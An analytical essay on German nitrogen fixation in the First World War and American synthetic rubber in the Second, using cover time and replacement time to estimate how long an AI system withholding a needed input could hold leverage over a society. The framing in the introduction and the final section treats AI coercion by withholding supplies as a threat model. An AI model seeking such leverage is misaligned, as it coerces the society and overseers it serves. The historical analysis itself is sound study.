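# Wartime crash programs for cut-off materials: German nitrogen, American rubber and the lesson for AI-held bottlenecks

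## What was cut off in 1914 and 1942

Wartime crash programs are among the better evidence on how long someone can hold power over a country by withholding an input it needs. A crash program is a state-backed effort to build a substitute industry at top priority, accepting high costs and parallel, possibly wasted, investment. Germany ran one for nitrogen compounds in the First World War, after the British navy stopped Germany's imports of nitrate from Chile. The United States ran one for rubber in the Second World War, after Japan overran the plantations of Southeast Asia.

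An AI-held bottleneck is an input or service that a society needs and that an AI system, rather than a person or state, can withhold. The speed at which Germany and the United States found other ways to meet their wartime needs may help in estimating how long such a bottleneck could last, although no wartime material was AI-held.

### Nitrogen for fields and shells

Plants need nitrogen to build protein. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs too tightly for crops to use. Farmers therefore have to supply fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. Before 1914 the main traded source was Chilean nitrate, or saltpetre, a sodium nitrate that mining companies dug out of the Atacama Desert. Chile had taken the deposits from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–1883. They still accounted for more than half of the world's nitrogen production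 in 1913, according to the encyclopedia article *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014).

Armies also needed nitrogen, to make explosives. The main high explosives of the period, TNT and picric acid, consist of a ring of carbon atoms, which chemists got from coal tar, with nitro groups attached. Each nitro group is one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms. The nitro groups put oxygen in the same molecule as the carbon and hydrogen, so the charge can burn in an instant without air. Chemists attach them with concentrated nitric acid. One molecule of toluene reacts with three molecules of the acid to form TNT.

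A ton of TNT takes at least 0.83 tons of nitric acid, which takes at least 1.1 tons of Chilean nitrate to make. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis 2015) gives the German military's estimated need in late 1914 as 12,000 tons of explosives a month or more. If all 12,000 tons had been TNT, made without waste, they would have required about 160,000 tons of nitrate a year, a little over a fifth of what Germany took from Chile in 1913. So the army at first needed a fairly small share of prewar imports, and farmers had been using most of the rest. Worldwide, powder and explosives took one-fifth of Chilean exports before the war and almost four-fifths after it began, according to Bastias Saavedra.

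Germany was the largest buyer of Chilean nitrate, but it had other sources of fixed nitrogen. Gasworks and coke ovens gave off ammonia as a by-product of heating coal, and their owners sold it to farmers as ammonium sulphate. Norwegian works made nitrate by blowing air through an electric arc. Some German firms used the cyanamide process, an older and power-hungry route that fixes nitrogen by heating calcium carbide in it. The newest method was the Haber-Bosch process, in which the chemical company BASF made ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen gas at high pressure over a catalyst. For 1913, Travis gives these figures, which come from a German newspaper account of 1919:

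| Source | Product (tons) | Nitrogen in it (tons) | Share of nitrogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chilean nitrate | 750,000 | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonium sulphate from gasworks | 460,000 | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 35,000 | 4,500 | 2% |
| Ammonium sulphate from Haber-Bosch ammonia | 20,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Total | | 222,500 | |

The Haber-Bosch number is probably too high. BASF's works at Oppau began production on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day and soon reached 30. Even at 30 tons from the first day, the plant would have fixed less than 3,000 tons of nitrogen by the end of the year. By either number, the process that later became famous for saving Germany's nitrogen supply provided less than 2 percent of it just before the war.

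Nearly all of the nitrogen from German sources came as ammonia or cyanamide, which farmers could put on their fields but explosives makers could not use directly. This difference, which the table does not show, mattered a great deal to the army. Making nitric acid for explosives from ammonia requires burning the ammonia over a catalyst, a step called ammonia oxidation, which German firms did only on a small scale in 1913. Chile supplied 96 percent of the nitrogen that reached Germany already in the form of nitrate. Losing Chilean nitrate therefore cut off about half of Germany's fertilizer supply and almost all of its usual raw material for explosives.

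### Rubber in a motorized economy

Natural rubber comes from the sap of *Hevea brasiliensis*, a tree that needs the warm, moist climate found near the equator. The tree is native to Brazil, but a leaf blight there kills densely planted trees, and by the 1930s Southeast Asian plantations supplied nearly the whole world. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) calls rubber the one strategic material for which the United States had effectively no domestic source.

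American factories used 591,000 long tons of natural rubber in 1939 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and 781,259 in 1941, as the economy recovered from the Depression. About 70 percent of it went into tires, and the country had 27 million cars and 5 million trucks running on them. No other material would work for a tire's tread or its carcass, the fabric-and-rubber body underneath. The rest of the rubber went into several hundred other products. *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) lists hose, factory belting, electrical insulation, battery separators, industrial footwear and medical equipment among them. President Roosevelt had appointed the committee, made up of the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT, in August 1942, and it reported the next month.

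The committee worried that the war had raised military demand for rubber while cutting off the supply. Conant and colleagues estimated essential requirements for 1943 at 574,000 tons, which covered the armed forces, trucks and buses, industrial uses and the needs of allies, but no tires for private cars. That was nearly as much as the whole country had used in a year before the war, when car tires alone took about 250,000 tons of crude rubber. The committee could not ignore private cars, because American workers drove to their factories and farmers drove to market. In its view, no other economy depended nearly as much on motor transport.

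Japan cut off 97 percent of the American rubber supply according to Field, and 90 percent according to Conant and colleagues. Ceylon, which stayed in Allied hands, may explain part of the difference, though neither offers this explanation. The difference matters little in practice because the remaining producers were tiny by comparison. Field cites an estimate that a year's output from Africa, South America and Mexico would have lasted American users two weeks at the 1941 rate.

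### How the supplies stopped

In 1909 ten naval powers agreed in London on the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War*, which listed goods that no belligerent could treat as contraband, including rubber and "nitrates and phosphates for agricultural purposes". The limit to agricultural purposes would have been hard to apply, because the same nitrate could go to a farm or a shell factory. The Declaration never took effect as a treaty, and *Prize law during the world war*, a study of how wartime courts dealt with captured ships and cargoes, reports that the belligerents in the First World War disregarded the list and declared many of the goods on it contraband. In 1914, according to Field, Britain withheld East Asian rubber from the United States for two weeks, until the Americans agreed not to re-export it to Germany.

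People had also foreseen both losses. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote in a German newspaper in 1903 that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless", and that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost unable to fight. The army seems to have paid little attention. Travis describes how Carl Bosch, the engineer who had built BASF's ammonia works, explained to War Ministry officials in Berlin in the autumn of 1914 that explosives needed nitric acid and that most of the acid came from Chilean nitrate. The army had planned for a quick victory over France, and nitrate supply became a pressing problem only after that plan failed on the Marne in September.

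Accounts differ on whether Americans saw the rubber shortage coming. Conant and colleagues wrote that when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, "few believed" it could remove 90 percent of the supply. Field thinks such claims are hindsight, and that planners widely expected a war with Japan to have this result. The documents he cites support him, at least about planners. Dwight Eisenhower, then an obscure army major, reported in 1930 that a shortage would "rapidly become acute" if an enemy cut the sea routes to Southeast Asia, and in September 1940 the official in charge of raw materials for defense wrote to Roosevelt about the severity of the threat.

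Naval fighting off South America decided control of the nitrate trade. On 1 November 1914 a German squadron under Admiral von Spee defeated a British one near Coronel, on the Chilean coast, and for some weeks Allied nitrate shipments were in danger. On 8 December a stronger British force caught Spee at the Battle of the Falkland Islands and sank his flagship with him aboard. From then until the end of the war, Travis writes, the Royal Navy's blockade cut Germany off from any direct supply of Chilean nitrate.

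Caveman Chemistry, a popular book on the history of chemical processes, gives an earlier date for the end of the supply, the outbreak of war in August. The trade figures are compatible with that date. According to Bastias Saavedra, Germany took 32.9 percent of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913, 23.0 percent in 1914 and none from 1915 on. Seven months of normal buying followed by almost nothing would produce a share in the low twenties. The zeros cover only direct sales, however. The share going to "rest of Europe" jumped from 37.5 to 60.4 percent in 1915, and that column includes Germany's neutral neighbours as well as France and Italy, so some of the nitrate may have travelled on to Germany by land. The safest conclusion is that Germany had lost its direct supply by 8 December 1914 at the latest, and that the loss may have begun four months earlier.

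Japan cut off American rubber by seizing the source rather than blocking a trade route. It attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, took Singapore in February 1942, and quickly gained control of almost all the rubber-growing territory in Southeast Asia. Ships already at sea kept arriving for a while, and Field dates the almost complete end of supply to April. The United States imported 583,053 long tons of natural rubber from 1942 through 1945, compared with 1,023,631 in 1941 alone. The fall of Singapore is the natural date for the cut-off, though here too it could be placed a couple of months earlier or later.

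### Replacement time, cover time and gap

Three quantities let us compare the two cases and calculate how long a withholder's power lasts.

Replacement time is the time from the loss of supply until substitutes and savings together meet essential needs. Cover time is how long stocks last, which is the stock divided by the difference between monthly use and monthly new supply:

cover time = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly new supply)

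The gap is replacement time minus cover time. If it is positive, essential uses go unmet for that long. An essential use is a purpose that must be served, such as getting workers to a factory, not the good that usually serves it, such as a new tire.

Suppose a country needs 100 tons of a material a month, of which it makes 20 and imports 80, and it has 800 tons in store when imports stop. The store shrinks by 80 tons a month, so cover time is ten months. If new factories take fifteen months to supply the missing 80 tons a month, replacement time is fifteen months and the gap is five. During those five months the country has only 20 of the 100 tons it needs each month.

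Now suppose the government finds ways to serve the same purposes with 70 tons a month. The store shrinks by only 50 tons a month and lasts sixteen months. The new factories have to supply 50 tons a month instead of 80, which they might manage after twelve months. The gap is now minus four months, and no essential use goes unmet. Saving material both makes the stock last longer and reduces the amount the new factories have to supply.

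In the first version of the example, the withholder has leverage for fifteen months, but it can only threaten damage during the first ten, and the damage comes in the last five. A country that knows its gap is negative has much less reason to give in during the early months than one that knows its gap is five months, even though both lost the same imports on the same day.

The formula is crude in a few ways. Use and new supply change from month to month, and new factories start up gradually, so a real shortage has no sharp start or end. The formula gives the length of a shortage but not its depth, and a year at 90 percent of needs is much easier to bear than a month at 20 percent. A country also cannot run its stock down to zero, because factories need some material in hand to keep working.

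Roosevelt's committee did essentially this calculation for rubber in September 1942. With 578,000 tons in store on 1 July, needs of about 47,000 tons a month and imports of about 3,000, the formula gives a cover time of thirteen months, which agrees with the committee's warning that demand would exhaust the stock "before the end of next summer". Even that date was optimistic, because Conant and colleagues reckoned that manufacturers in the United States, Canada and Britain needed about 120,000 tons as working inventory, or two to three months of essential use.

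## Three readings of how cut-off countries cope

In September 1942 Roosevelt's committee warned that the American rubber stock could run out within a year. It never quite did, and writers disagree about why. Some say the government, once alarmed, built a new industry faster than any market would have. Economists who follow Mancur Olson say a rich economy is flexible enough to give up many uses of any one good without much harm. Field thinks other historians make the success look too easy, because the program drew on years of earlier work and the shortage still hurt the country badly.

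### Pressure and state direction

Advocates of industrial policy, or government support for chosen industries, treat synthetic rubber as one of its best results. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* (spring 2025) calls the program a "triumph" in its subtitle. Annual output rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945, from 51 plants that cost about a third as much as the Manhattan Project. According to the article, the Allied war effort would have stalled by 1944 without the program. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* (2025), a think tank commentary, credits the program with averting defeat.

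The case rests on how federal policy changed after Pearl Harbor while the chemistry stayed the same. Oil and rubber companies had been asking for a large federal program since 1939. Funding officials doubted that war would come and objected to the cost, so a plan for 100,000 tons a year shrank to 40,000, and for a while to four pilot plants of 2,500 tons each. Twelve days after the Japanese attack, the Attorney General approved a plan that let competing companies pool their patents without fear of antitrust prosecution. By late April 1942 the target was 800,000 tons.

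The government had already agreed, in May 1941, to take over the commercial risk. The main product was a synthetic rubber made from butadiene and styrene, known in wartime America as GR-S (Government Rubber-Styrene). It cost more than natural rubber, so a company that built its own plant might lose its money once plantation rubber became available again. The government paid for nearly all the plants, owned them, leased them to the companies for a dollar a year and contracted to buy the output.

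A government in a hurry can also pay for several methods at once. Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum or from grain alcohol. Petroleum was much cheaper, and planners gave it most of the capacity, but the petroleum plants fell far behind in 1943. The alcohol plants had a third of the planned capacity that year and supplied 83 percent of the butadiene for GR-S. A program run to minimize cost would have built few of them, and the big oil and rubber companies had argued against building them.

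In the spring of 1941, Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey told officials that the American rubber program would need 24 to 30 months to reach large-scale production, while the government's lenders had suggested 18. On this view, a rich country with a single authority in charge would need roughly 18 to 30 months, and would use up money and steel and waste some plants. Delay comes mostly from politics, so a more resolute government could expect to do better than Roosevelt's did.

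After listing the program's quarrels and false starts, however, the article in American Affairs concedes that the success was "a wonder" and that an improvised stockpile kept the economy going until the plants opened. A government with the same resolve but no stockpile would have built the same industry too late.

### Essential uses rather than essential goods

In 1899 the Russian banker Ivan Bloch estimated how long the European powers could feed themselves if war stopped their trade. He thought England would run out of food after three months, while Russia, a grain exporter, could last longest. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, points out that nearly the opposite happened in the First World War, when Britain had no hunger deaths and the more agrarian economies of the continent wore down fastest.

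Olson, an American economist, tried to explain such results in his 1963 book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*. The economic historian Mark Harrison sets out the argument in a VoxEU column.

The argument starts from the last unit of a good, not the whole supply. People buy food until another pound spent on it would do them no more good than a pound spent on something else. A small cut in food therefore hurts about as much as an equally expensive cut in clothing or coal, even though nobody can live without food. When people lose part of a supply, they first give up the uses they value least, and in a rich country much of the food goes to uses that nobody needs in order to live. According to Olson, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. People can also usually meet the remaining needs in more than one way, such as by getting calories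 from potatoes instead of wheat.

In a made-up example, a country uses 100 tons of grain a month. Forty tons worth £100 a ton go into bread, 40 tons worth £20 a ton feed animals, and 20 tons worth £10 a ton go to brewers. The grain is worth £5,000 a month in total. Potatoes can replace up to 20 tons of the bread grain, at an extra cost of £15 for each ton replaced. The table gives the monthly loss if a blockade stops half the grain and if it stops nine-tenths.

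| Grain lost | Loss if every use shrinks in proportion | Loss if the least valuable uses go first | Loss if potatoes also replace bread grain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tons | £2,500 | £800 | £700 |
| 90 tons | £4,500 | £4,000 | £2,300 |

When the country loses half its grain, it stops brewing, cuts animal feed by 30 tons, and still has all its bread. Choosing what to drop accounts for nearly all of the harm avoided, and potatoes hardly matter. When it loses nine-tenths, it has little left to drop except bread, and potatoes help far more. A poorer country that used only the 40 tons for bread would have had no lesser uses to give up.

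The example does not distinguish whose pounds it adds up. In an open market, rich drinkers may outbid poor bread-eaters, in which case the least necessary uses are not cut first. Governments can try to correct this by rationing, with mixed success. According to Harrison, food rationing in Britain during the First World War narrowed the disadvantage of poor households, while in Germany that disadvantage grew.

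#### Britain in three wars

Olson asked how Britain, which depended on trade more than any other country, came through the Napoleonic War and both world wars without famine. In 1917 the German high command expected submarines to starve Britain out in weeks, and for a time they sank as much shipping as it had planned. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, draws on Olson to explain why the campaign failed. Prices and government orders moved land and labour into growing food, and people ate less meat and sugar and more bread and potatoes, with no loss of nutrition.

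Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, and home farms had made up only part of the difference. Yet throughout the war, calories eaten per person stayed about the same and the government never rationed bread or potatoes. Death rates among children and adult civilians were lower in 1942 than in 1939.

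The Napoleonic War is weaker evidence. Napoleon's trade policy, which Harrison calls a "self-blockade", aimed to keep British goods out of the markets that France and its allies controlled. It mainly attacked Britain's exports, so it was a poor test of whether Britain could live without imported food. In the two world wars Britain kept its Atlantic trade going, though it lost many ships. In all three wars, then, Britain lost some of its supply but not nearly all of it.

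#### When substitution runs out

Olson first worked out the idea for the case of bombing. In 1943 American bombers destroyed much of the ball-bearing industry around Schweinfurt, which had about half of Germany's capacity. Allied analysts expected arms production to halt, because every military vehicle contained ball bearings, but the raids had almost no effect on it. German firms used up their inventories, switched to plain bearings where those would do, and rebuilt the factories in scattered places. Olson blamed the mistaken forecast on models that assumed each product needs a fixed quantity of each input, which implies that losing any one input must be crippling.

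He expected substitution to blunt an attack mainly when the target was rich, so that every good had plenty of inessential uses, and when the attack stopped only part of the supply. His example of substitution failing was German oil in 1944. Germany had already built a synthetic oil industry to replace imports. Allied bombers then hit the plants repeatedly, and in August Germany also lost Romania's oilfields. By December its offensive in the Ardennes depended on capturing Allied fuel. The cause is disputed, however. British investigators later thought the bombing of the railways had mattered more than the bombing of the plants.

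These conditions distinguish farmers from explosives makers in the 1914 blockade of Germany. Farmers lost about half of their nitrogen and could ration the rest among crops and fields, while explosives makers lost nearly all of their usual raw material. The United States in 1942 was rich enough to meet Olson's first condition but failed the second because it lost more than 90 percent of its rubber supply.

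#### Slow, then powerful

Harrison accepts Olson's account of adaptation and extends it to attacks that last for years. He concludes from the two world wars that modern economies are resilient and that economic warfare works slowly but becomes powerful in the end. He adds that the threat of economic warfare is also powerful, though not always in the way its users hope.

Part of the delay comes from the attacker. In the First World War, German submarines took nearly a year to sink the first tenth of the shipping they would eventually sink, and almost three years to sink half. The target adds to the delay by using up stocks, buying through neutral countries and finding replacements. Harrison lists synthetic nitrates among the German replacements, along with flax for cotton and ground acorns for coffee. On this view, a new chemical plant is the same kind of response as the other replacements,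 though a more impressive one.

Every such replacement takes resources, and the demands add up. By 1917–18 hunger was causing illness and death in Germany. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the blockade, because Germany had also gone to war with major suppliers of its food and diverted resources from its own farms. Japan is the clearest case of a successful blockade. American submarines began blockading it in 1942, and the official American survey estimated that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945.

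In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) examined cases from three centuries and concluded that economic pressure worked best alongside fighting or a credible threat of it, and was ineffective without either. Threats could also backfire. According to Harrison's VoxEU column, American oil sanctions in 1941 triggered the attack on Pearl Harbor. If so, an attempt to deny Japan oil helped cause the loss of American rubber supplies.

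On this view, a cutoff does gradual damage, and there is no date of collapse to look for. Essential needs are well below peacetime use, so the gap can be negative even if nobody builds a factory. The damage is small in the early months and grows with each later year, especially if the target is poor or has lost nearly all of the good.

### Earlier preparation and real damage

Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, disputes the beliefs that Americans created the rubber program almost without effort and that synthetic rubber was a nearly perfect replacement. Manufacturers had to blend GR-S with natural rubber for almost every product, and they could not use GR-S at all for airplane tires. The new industry therefore still needed the material that Japan had cut off, and by 1944 the shortage of natural rubber was limiting what factories could do with plentiful GR-S.

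The program also had a long head start. The German chemical company IG Farben had developed the rubber in 1929, and Standard Oil held the American rights through a partnership with IG Farben. Standard described a national program to military officials in 1939, and the basic design was in place by November 1940. The government therefore did not have to fund the product's invention or wait for it after Singapore fell.

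A comparison within the program supports this reading. Companies already made styrene commercially, and neither styrene nor the step that joins it to butadiene caused serious trouble. Butadiene had no other commercial use, so almost nobody had experience making it, and it held up the whole program. All three steps had the same funding and the same urgency. The comparison is imperfect because construction had started on some of the rubber plants by September 1941 but on none of the butadiene plants before Pearl Harbor, so a late start as well as inexperience delayed butadiene.

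Field focuses more on the time the country wasted than on the time it saved. He argues that officials could have prepared by storing more natural rubber, growing guayule (a desert shrub that contains rubber), or starting the synthetic rubber factories earlier. They had done little or none of each by December 1941. He puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, the banker and politician who controlled federal lending. Jones held out for lower rubber prices and in February 1941 cancelled the synthetic program as it was taking shape.

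Field compares the program's cost with that of a bigger stockpile. American plants made about 1.34 million long tons of synthetic rubber during the war. At the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, the same weight of natural rubber would have cost about $600 million, and storing it another $180 million. The synthetic plants cost $700 million to build and, by his estimate, $1,460 million to run for two years. On these figures, the stockpile would have saved about $1.4 billion and provided better rubber.

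The calculation assumes that the United States could have bought the extra rubber, more than it imported in all of 1941, at the old price. Jones later said that bidding harder would have led growers to hold back rubber in the hope of higher prices. Field replies that the growers had spare capacity and that Jones could have pressed them with the threat of American synthetic rubber. This reply deals with prices better than with transport, since ships were scarce too. The purchases would also have had to start early and run for years, when nobody could be sure of war. Field compares the expense to house insurance, which looks wasteful in any year without a fire.

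The damage Field describes is slower factory work and weaker armies. He argues that the shortage made an invasion of France in 1943 close to impossible, and the article in American Affairs also lists it among the reasons the invasion was delayed to 1944. An official in charge of rubber at the War Production Board, the agency that ran the industrial war effort, said in November 1945 that lack of rubber had not delayed any military operation. Field doubts this, and an official is not the most reliable source on his own program.

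On this reading, a country that loses a supply and has no designs, patents or trained engineers should expect to need much longer than the United States did. It should also expect heavy costs even if its stock never runs out. Those costs would mostly be lost output and postponed plans, which are easy to overlook when counting only the new plants.

### Where the readings part

One disagreement is about when to start counting. According to American Affairs, rubber production caught up with wartime demand in the second quarter of 1944, a little over two years after the fall of Singapore but about fifteen years after IG Farben developed the rubber. The shorter figure is the right measure of how long the United States needed to replace its supply in 1942. Advocates of crash programs tend to use it as a forecast for countries that start with less knowledge, but it is a poor one.

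It is also unclear whether new production or reduced use closed the gap. By Field's figures, American rubber use fell by about half from 1941 to 1942, before the big synthetic plants opened. An Olsonian would see people dropping their least valuable uses, while Field would see a country going short. The fall in use fits both readings, so deciding between them requires knowing what people gave up and whether the war effort suffered.

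The famous cases may not be typical. People remember them partly because the substitutes arrived, and Germany and the United States both had strong chemical industries to begin with. Research on economic warfare is also narrow. Harrison estimates that at least 80 percent of what scholars think they know about it comes from one country, Germany, between 1914 and 1945. Failed programs may show whether pressure and money are enough without a strong chemical industry to start from.

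Finally, the record may not apply to a different kind of holder, such as an AI system. Britain in 1914 and Japan in 1942 could stop ships or seize plantations, but could do little to the factories where their enemies made substitutes. The target did much worse when attackers could reach those factories, as Allied bombers reached the German oil plants. The cut-off countries were also at war, and Harrison argues in his VoxEU column that economic warfare makes civilians angry and more willing to accept substitutes they would refuse in peacetime. A holder that withheld something without provoking that anger might face a less determined effort to replace it.

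## What each country could already make before supply stopped

When the Royal Navy cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrate in December 1914, a German factory had already been making ammonia using nitrogen from the air for fifteen months. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American companies held patents on synthetic rubber and had tested tires made from it, but nobody had begun building a large plant for butadiene, its main ingredient. Both countries had therefore done part of the work before their crash programs began, and how much they had done determines how much of the programs' famous speed can be credited to wartime effort.

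### Cyanamide

In the 1890s, European chemists began a serious search for ways to fix nitrogen from the air, partly because they feared Chile's nitrate deposits would run out. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 of a fertilizer crisis once the deposits were exhausted. According to Travis, estimates of how long that would take ran from twenty years to more than a century, with the nitrate industry giving the longest.

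The cyanamide process was the first to reach German factories. In 1895 Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, two chemists looking for a cheaper way to make the cyanide used in gold mining, found that calcium carbide absorbs nitrogen when heated. Manufacturers make carbide from coal and lime in an electric furnace. The reaction is

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

The product, calcium cyanamide, gives off ammonia in damp soil, so farmers can spread it on their fields as it is. A factory can also treat it with steam and collect the ammonia:

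CaCN₂ + 3H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2NH₃

Twelve years passed between the discovery and steady production. Chemists did not identify the product until 1898, and nobody proposed it as a fertilizer until 1901. The carbide had to reach 1,000 to 1,600°C, and in the first factory, in central Italy, the vessels, which were heated from outside, soon failed. Frank then put a carbon rod through the middle of the carbide and heated the rod electrically, and the reaction spread outward from it over about a day and a half. Meanwhile another chemist, Ferdinand Polzenius, found that adding calcium chloride let the reaction run at 700 to 800°C. A German factory using his method lost money in 1904. A second, at Knapsack near Cologne, opened in October 1907, and the Italian works restarted the same year.

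By 1914 German factories made a quarter of the world's cyanamide, most of it at a works in Bavaria that ran on hydroelectric power. The need for cheap electricity limited where owners could build plants. But the chemistry was already worked out, so a government that wanted more cyanamide mainly had to pay for furnaces and power stations.

### Why ammonia needs pressure, a catalyst and recirculation

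The Haber-Bosch process rests on a reaction that runs in both directions:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Some of the ammonia that forms breaks up again into nitrogen and hydrogen. At a given temperature and pressure, the mixture reaches equilibrium at a fixed share of ammonia, where ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. Forming ammonia releases heat, so raising the temperature lowers this share. The reaction also turns four volumes of gas into two, so raising the pressure increases the share.

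Low temperature and high pressure would therefore give the most ammonia, but at low temperatures nitrogen and hydrogen react too slowly to be useful. Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, started on the problem in 1904 at ordinary pressure. At 1,000°C he got 0.005 percent ammonia. Walther Nernst, a leading physical chemist who had run his own experiments under pressure, claimed that even this was more than theory allowed. The quarrel pushed Haber to work under pressure too.

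The effect of pressure follows from a general law of chemical equilibrium. If p stands for the pressure that each gas contributes, then at a fixed temperature

p(NH₃)² ÷ [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³] = K

where K is a constant that falls as the temperature rises. Suppose the mixture has three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, a total pressure P, and a share x of ammonia. The three gases then contribute xP, (1 − x)P/4 and 3(1 − x)P/4, and the law reduces to

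x ÷ (1 − x)² = c × P

where c again depends only on temperature. As long as x is small, doubling the pressure roughly doubles the share of ammonia.

Haber calculated that at 600°C and 200 atmospheres the mixture would settle at about 8 percent ammonia. At the same temperature and ordinary pressure, the formula gives 0.05 percent. Pressure alone would not have been enough, because applying the formula to Haber's earlier result gives only about 1 percent at 200 atmospheres and 1,000°C. The *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's Nobel Prize also says that earlier experiments had shown it was useless to go much above 600°C. Haber needed a catalyst that would make the gases react quickly at that temperature. A catalyst speeds the reaction in both directions, so the mixture reaches equilibrium sooner but with the same share of ammonia.

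Even at 8 percent ammonia, only about 15 percent of the gas fed in has reacted, because each volume of ammonia uses up two volumes of gas. Haber's assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built an apparatus that cooled the outgoing gas until the ammonia turned liquid, drained it off, and sent the rest around again with fresh gas. Without recirculation, most of the hydrogen would have been wasted, and hydrogen turned out to be the largest cost of the process. The apparatus also used the hot gas leaving the catalyst to warm the gas coming in.

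### From a bench in Karlsruhe to Oppau

BASF had been funding Haber since 1908, though it thought electric arcs were a more promising way to fix nitrogen. On 1 July 1909 Carl Bosch and two colleagues came to Karlsruhe to see Haber's apparatus run. A seal failed under the pressure, and Bosch went home before it was repaired. Alwin Mittasch, a BASF chemist, stayed and saw the apparatus produce liquid ammonia the next day. After some argument, BASF decided to scale up the machine, which was less than a metre high, for industrial production.

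Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that BASF's purchase of about 100 grams was probably most of the world's supply, according to Travis. Bosch (1932) put the world's supply at a few kilograms in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*. Either amount was too little for a large industry. Mittasch's group built 24 identical test reactors, each holding about two grams of material, and ran them day and night. After more than 2,000 tests, they settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances, which was cheap and lasted well. They kept improving it and eventually ran about 20,000 tests in total.

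The reactor was harder to build. In 1910 Bosch set up two steel tubes with walls about three centimetres thick, in a reinforced concrete chamber far from the busy parts of the works. Both burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained in metallurgy, examined the steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers rarely did then. He found that hydrogen, not nitrogen as he had suspected, had seeped into the hot steel and reacted with the carbon that makes steel strong. The reaction formed methane, which was trapped under enormous pressure and cracked the metal from inside. The other metals his team tried either broke down too or let the hydrogen through.

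Bosch accepted that hydrogen would get into the reactor wall, so he built the wall in two layers. A thin lining of soft, low-carbon steel held in the gas, and a thick jacket of strong steel around it withstood the pressure. A little hydrogen still passed through the lining, but grooves on the lining's outer surface and small holes in the jacket let it escape before it could build up pressure and attack the strong steel. The first reactor with this double wall dates from March 1911.

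Turning it into a working factory took another two and a half years. The engineers had been heating the reactors from outside, and the jackets buckled, cracked and sometimes exploded, so they heated the reactors from inside by burning a little of the hydrogen there. The compressors on the market were made for air and ran for half a day at most before stopping, and a stoppage anywhere disrupted the whole plant for hours. BASF had to develop its own compressors, as well as a way of getting cheap hydrogen from coal.

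The Oppau works opened in September 1913, four years and two months after the demonstration in Karlsruhe. At 30 tons of ammonia a day, it could fix about 9,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Oppau and the cyanamide plants, which supplied about 6,000 tons, could together replace about 13 percent of the nitrogen Germany bought from Chile in 1913. Neither process produced nitric acid. A mining company had built the first large plant for making acid from ammonia in 1908, at Gerthe in the Ruhr, but its 1911 output of 1,495 tons would have lasted about five days at the rate the army was using it in late 1914. Even so, Germany in 1914 had factories it could copy for each step, from fixing nitrogen to making acid.

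### Synthetic rubber before the war

The high-pressure work at BASF also led, indirectly, to the American rights to synthetic rubber. BASF became part of IG Farben, whose chemists used the Oppau methods to turn coal into gasoline with hydrogen. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted to use similar methods on crude oil. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, dates the main agreements between the two companies to 1927 and 1929. Standard handed over shares worth $65 million for control of the gasoline process outside Germany. The companies also agreed to stay out of each other's business. They set up a joint company for new chemicals made from oil, and agreed that the partner that invented a process would own five-eighths of that process and the other partner three-eighths.

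The Library of Congress's short history *The Synthetic Rubber Project* dates the joint patents to the early 1920s, which is probably too early because IG Farben was not formed until 1925.

Rubber was a minor part of the bargain. Natural rubber consists of long, tangled chains of a small molecule called isoprene, and chemists had made a crude version from pure isoprene in the nineteenth century. Butadiene, a similar molecule, also forms rubbery chains. Solo credits the Russian chemist Lebedev with developing a cheap way of making butadiene for a prize that the Tsar's government offered before the First World War because it feared a blockade. That date may also be too early, because Solo says the Soviet Union had been making rubber on a large scale for only ten years by 1942. The Soviets made their butadiene from grain alcohol, and the Germans made theirs from coal and limestone.

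The coal process fell outside the agreement with Standard, but in the 1930s IG Farben began making butadiene from oil and gas, and the partners shared that work. Standard looked for a cheap way to make butadiene from oil or natural gas. By the late 1930s it had a process that worked but cost far too much. The Germans had more success turning butadiene into better rubber, and Standard had a share in the results. They developed Buna S, the tire rubber that Americans later called GR-S, and Buna N, which contained acrylonitrile instead of styrene and resisted oil.

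American companies had some synthetic rubbers of their own before the war. DuPont made neoprene, which resists oil. Goodyear began research in 1924 and built and tested the first American-made synthetic tire in 1937. That same year, two Standard chemists found that adding a little butadiene to chains of isobutylene, a by-product of oil refining, gave a stable rubber, which the company called butyl. Butyl holds air very well, which suited it to inner tubes, but Standard was not yet selling it when the war came. Refiners also needed isobutylene for aviation fuel, so making more butyl meant making less fuel. Neither neoprene nor butyl was an obvious replacement for the rubber in millions of tires, and Buna S was the main candidate.

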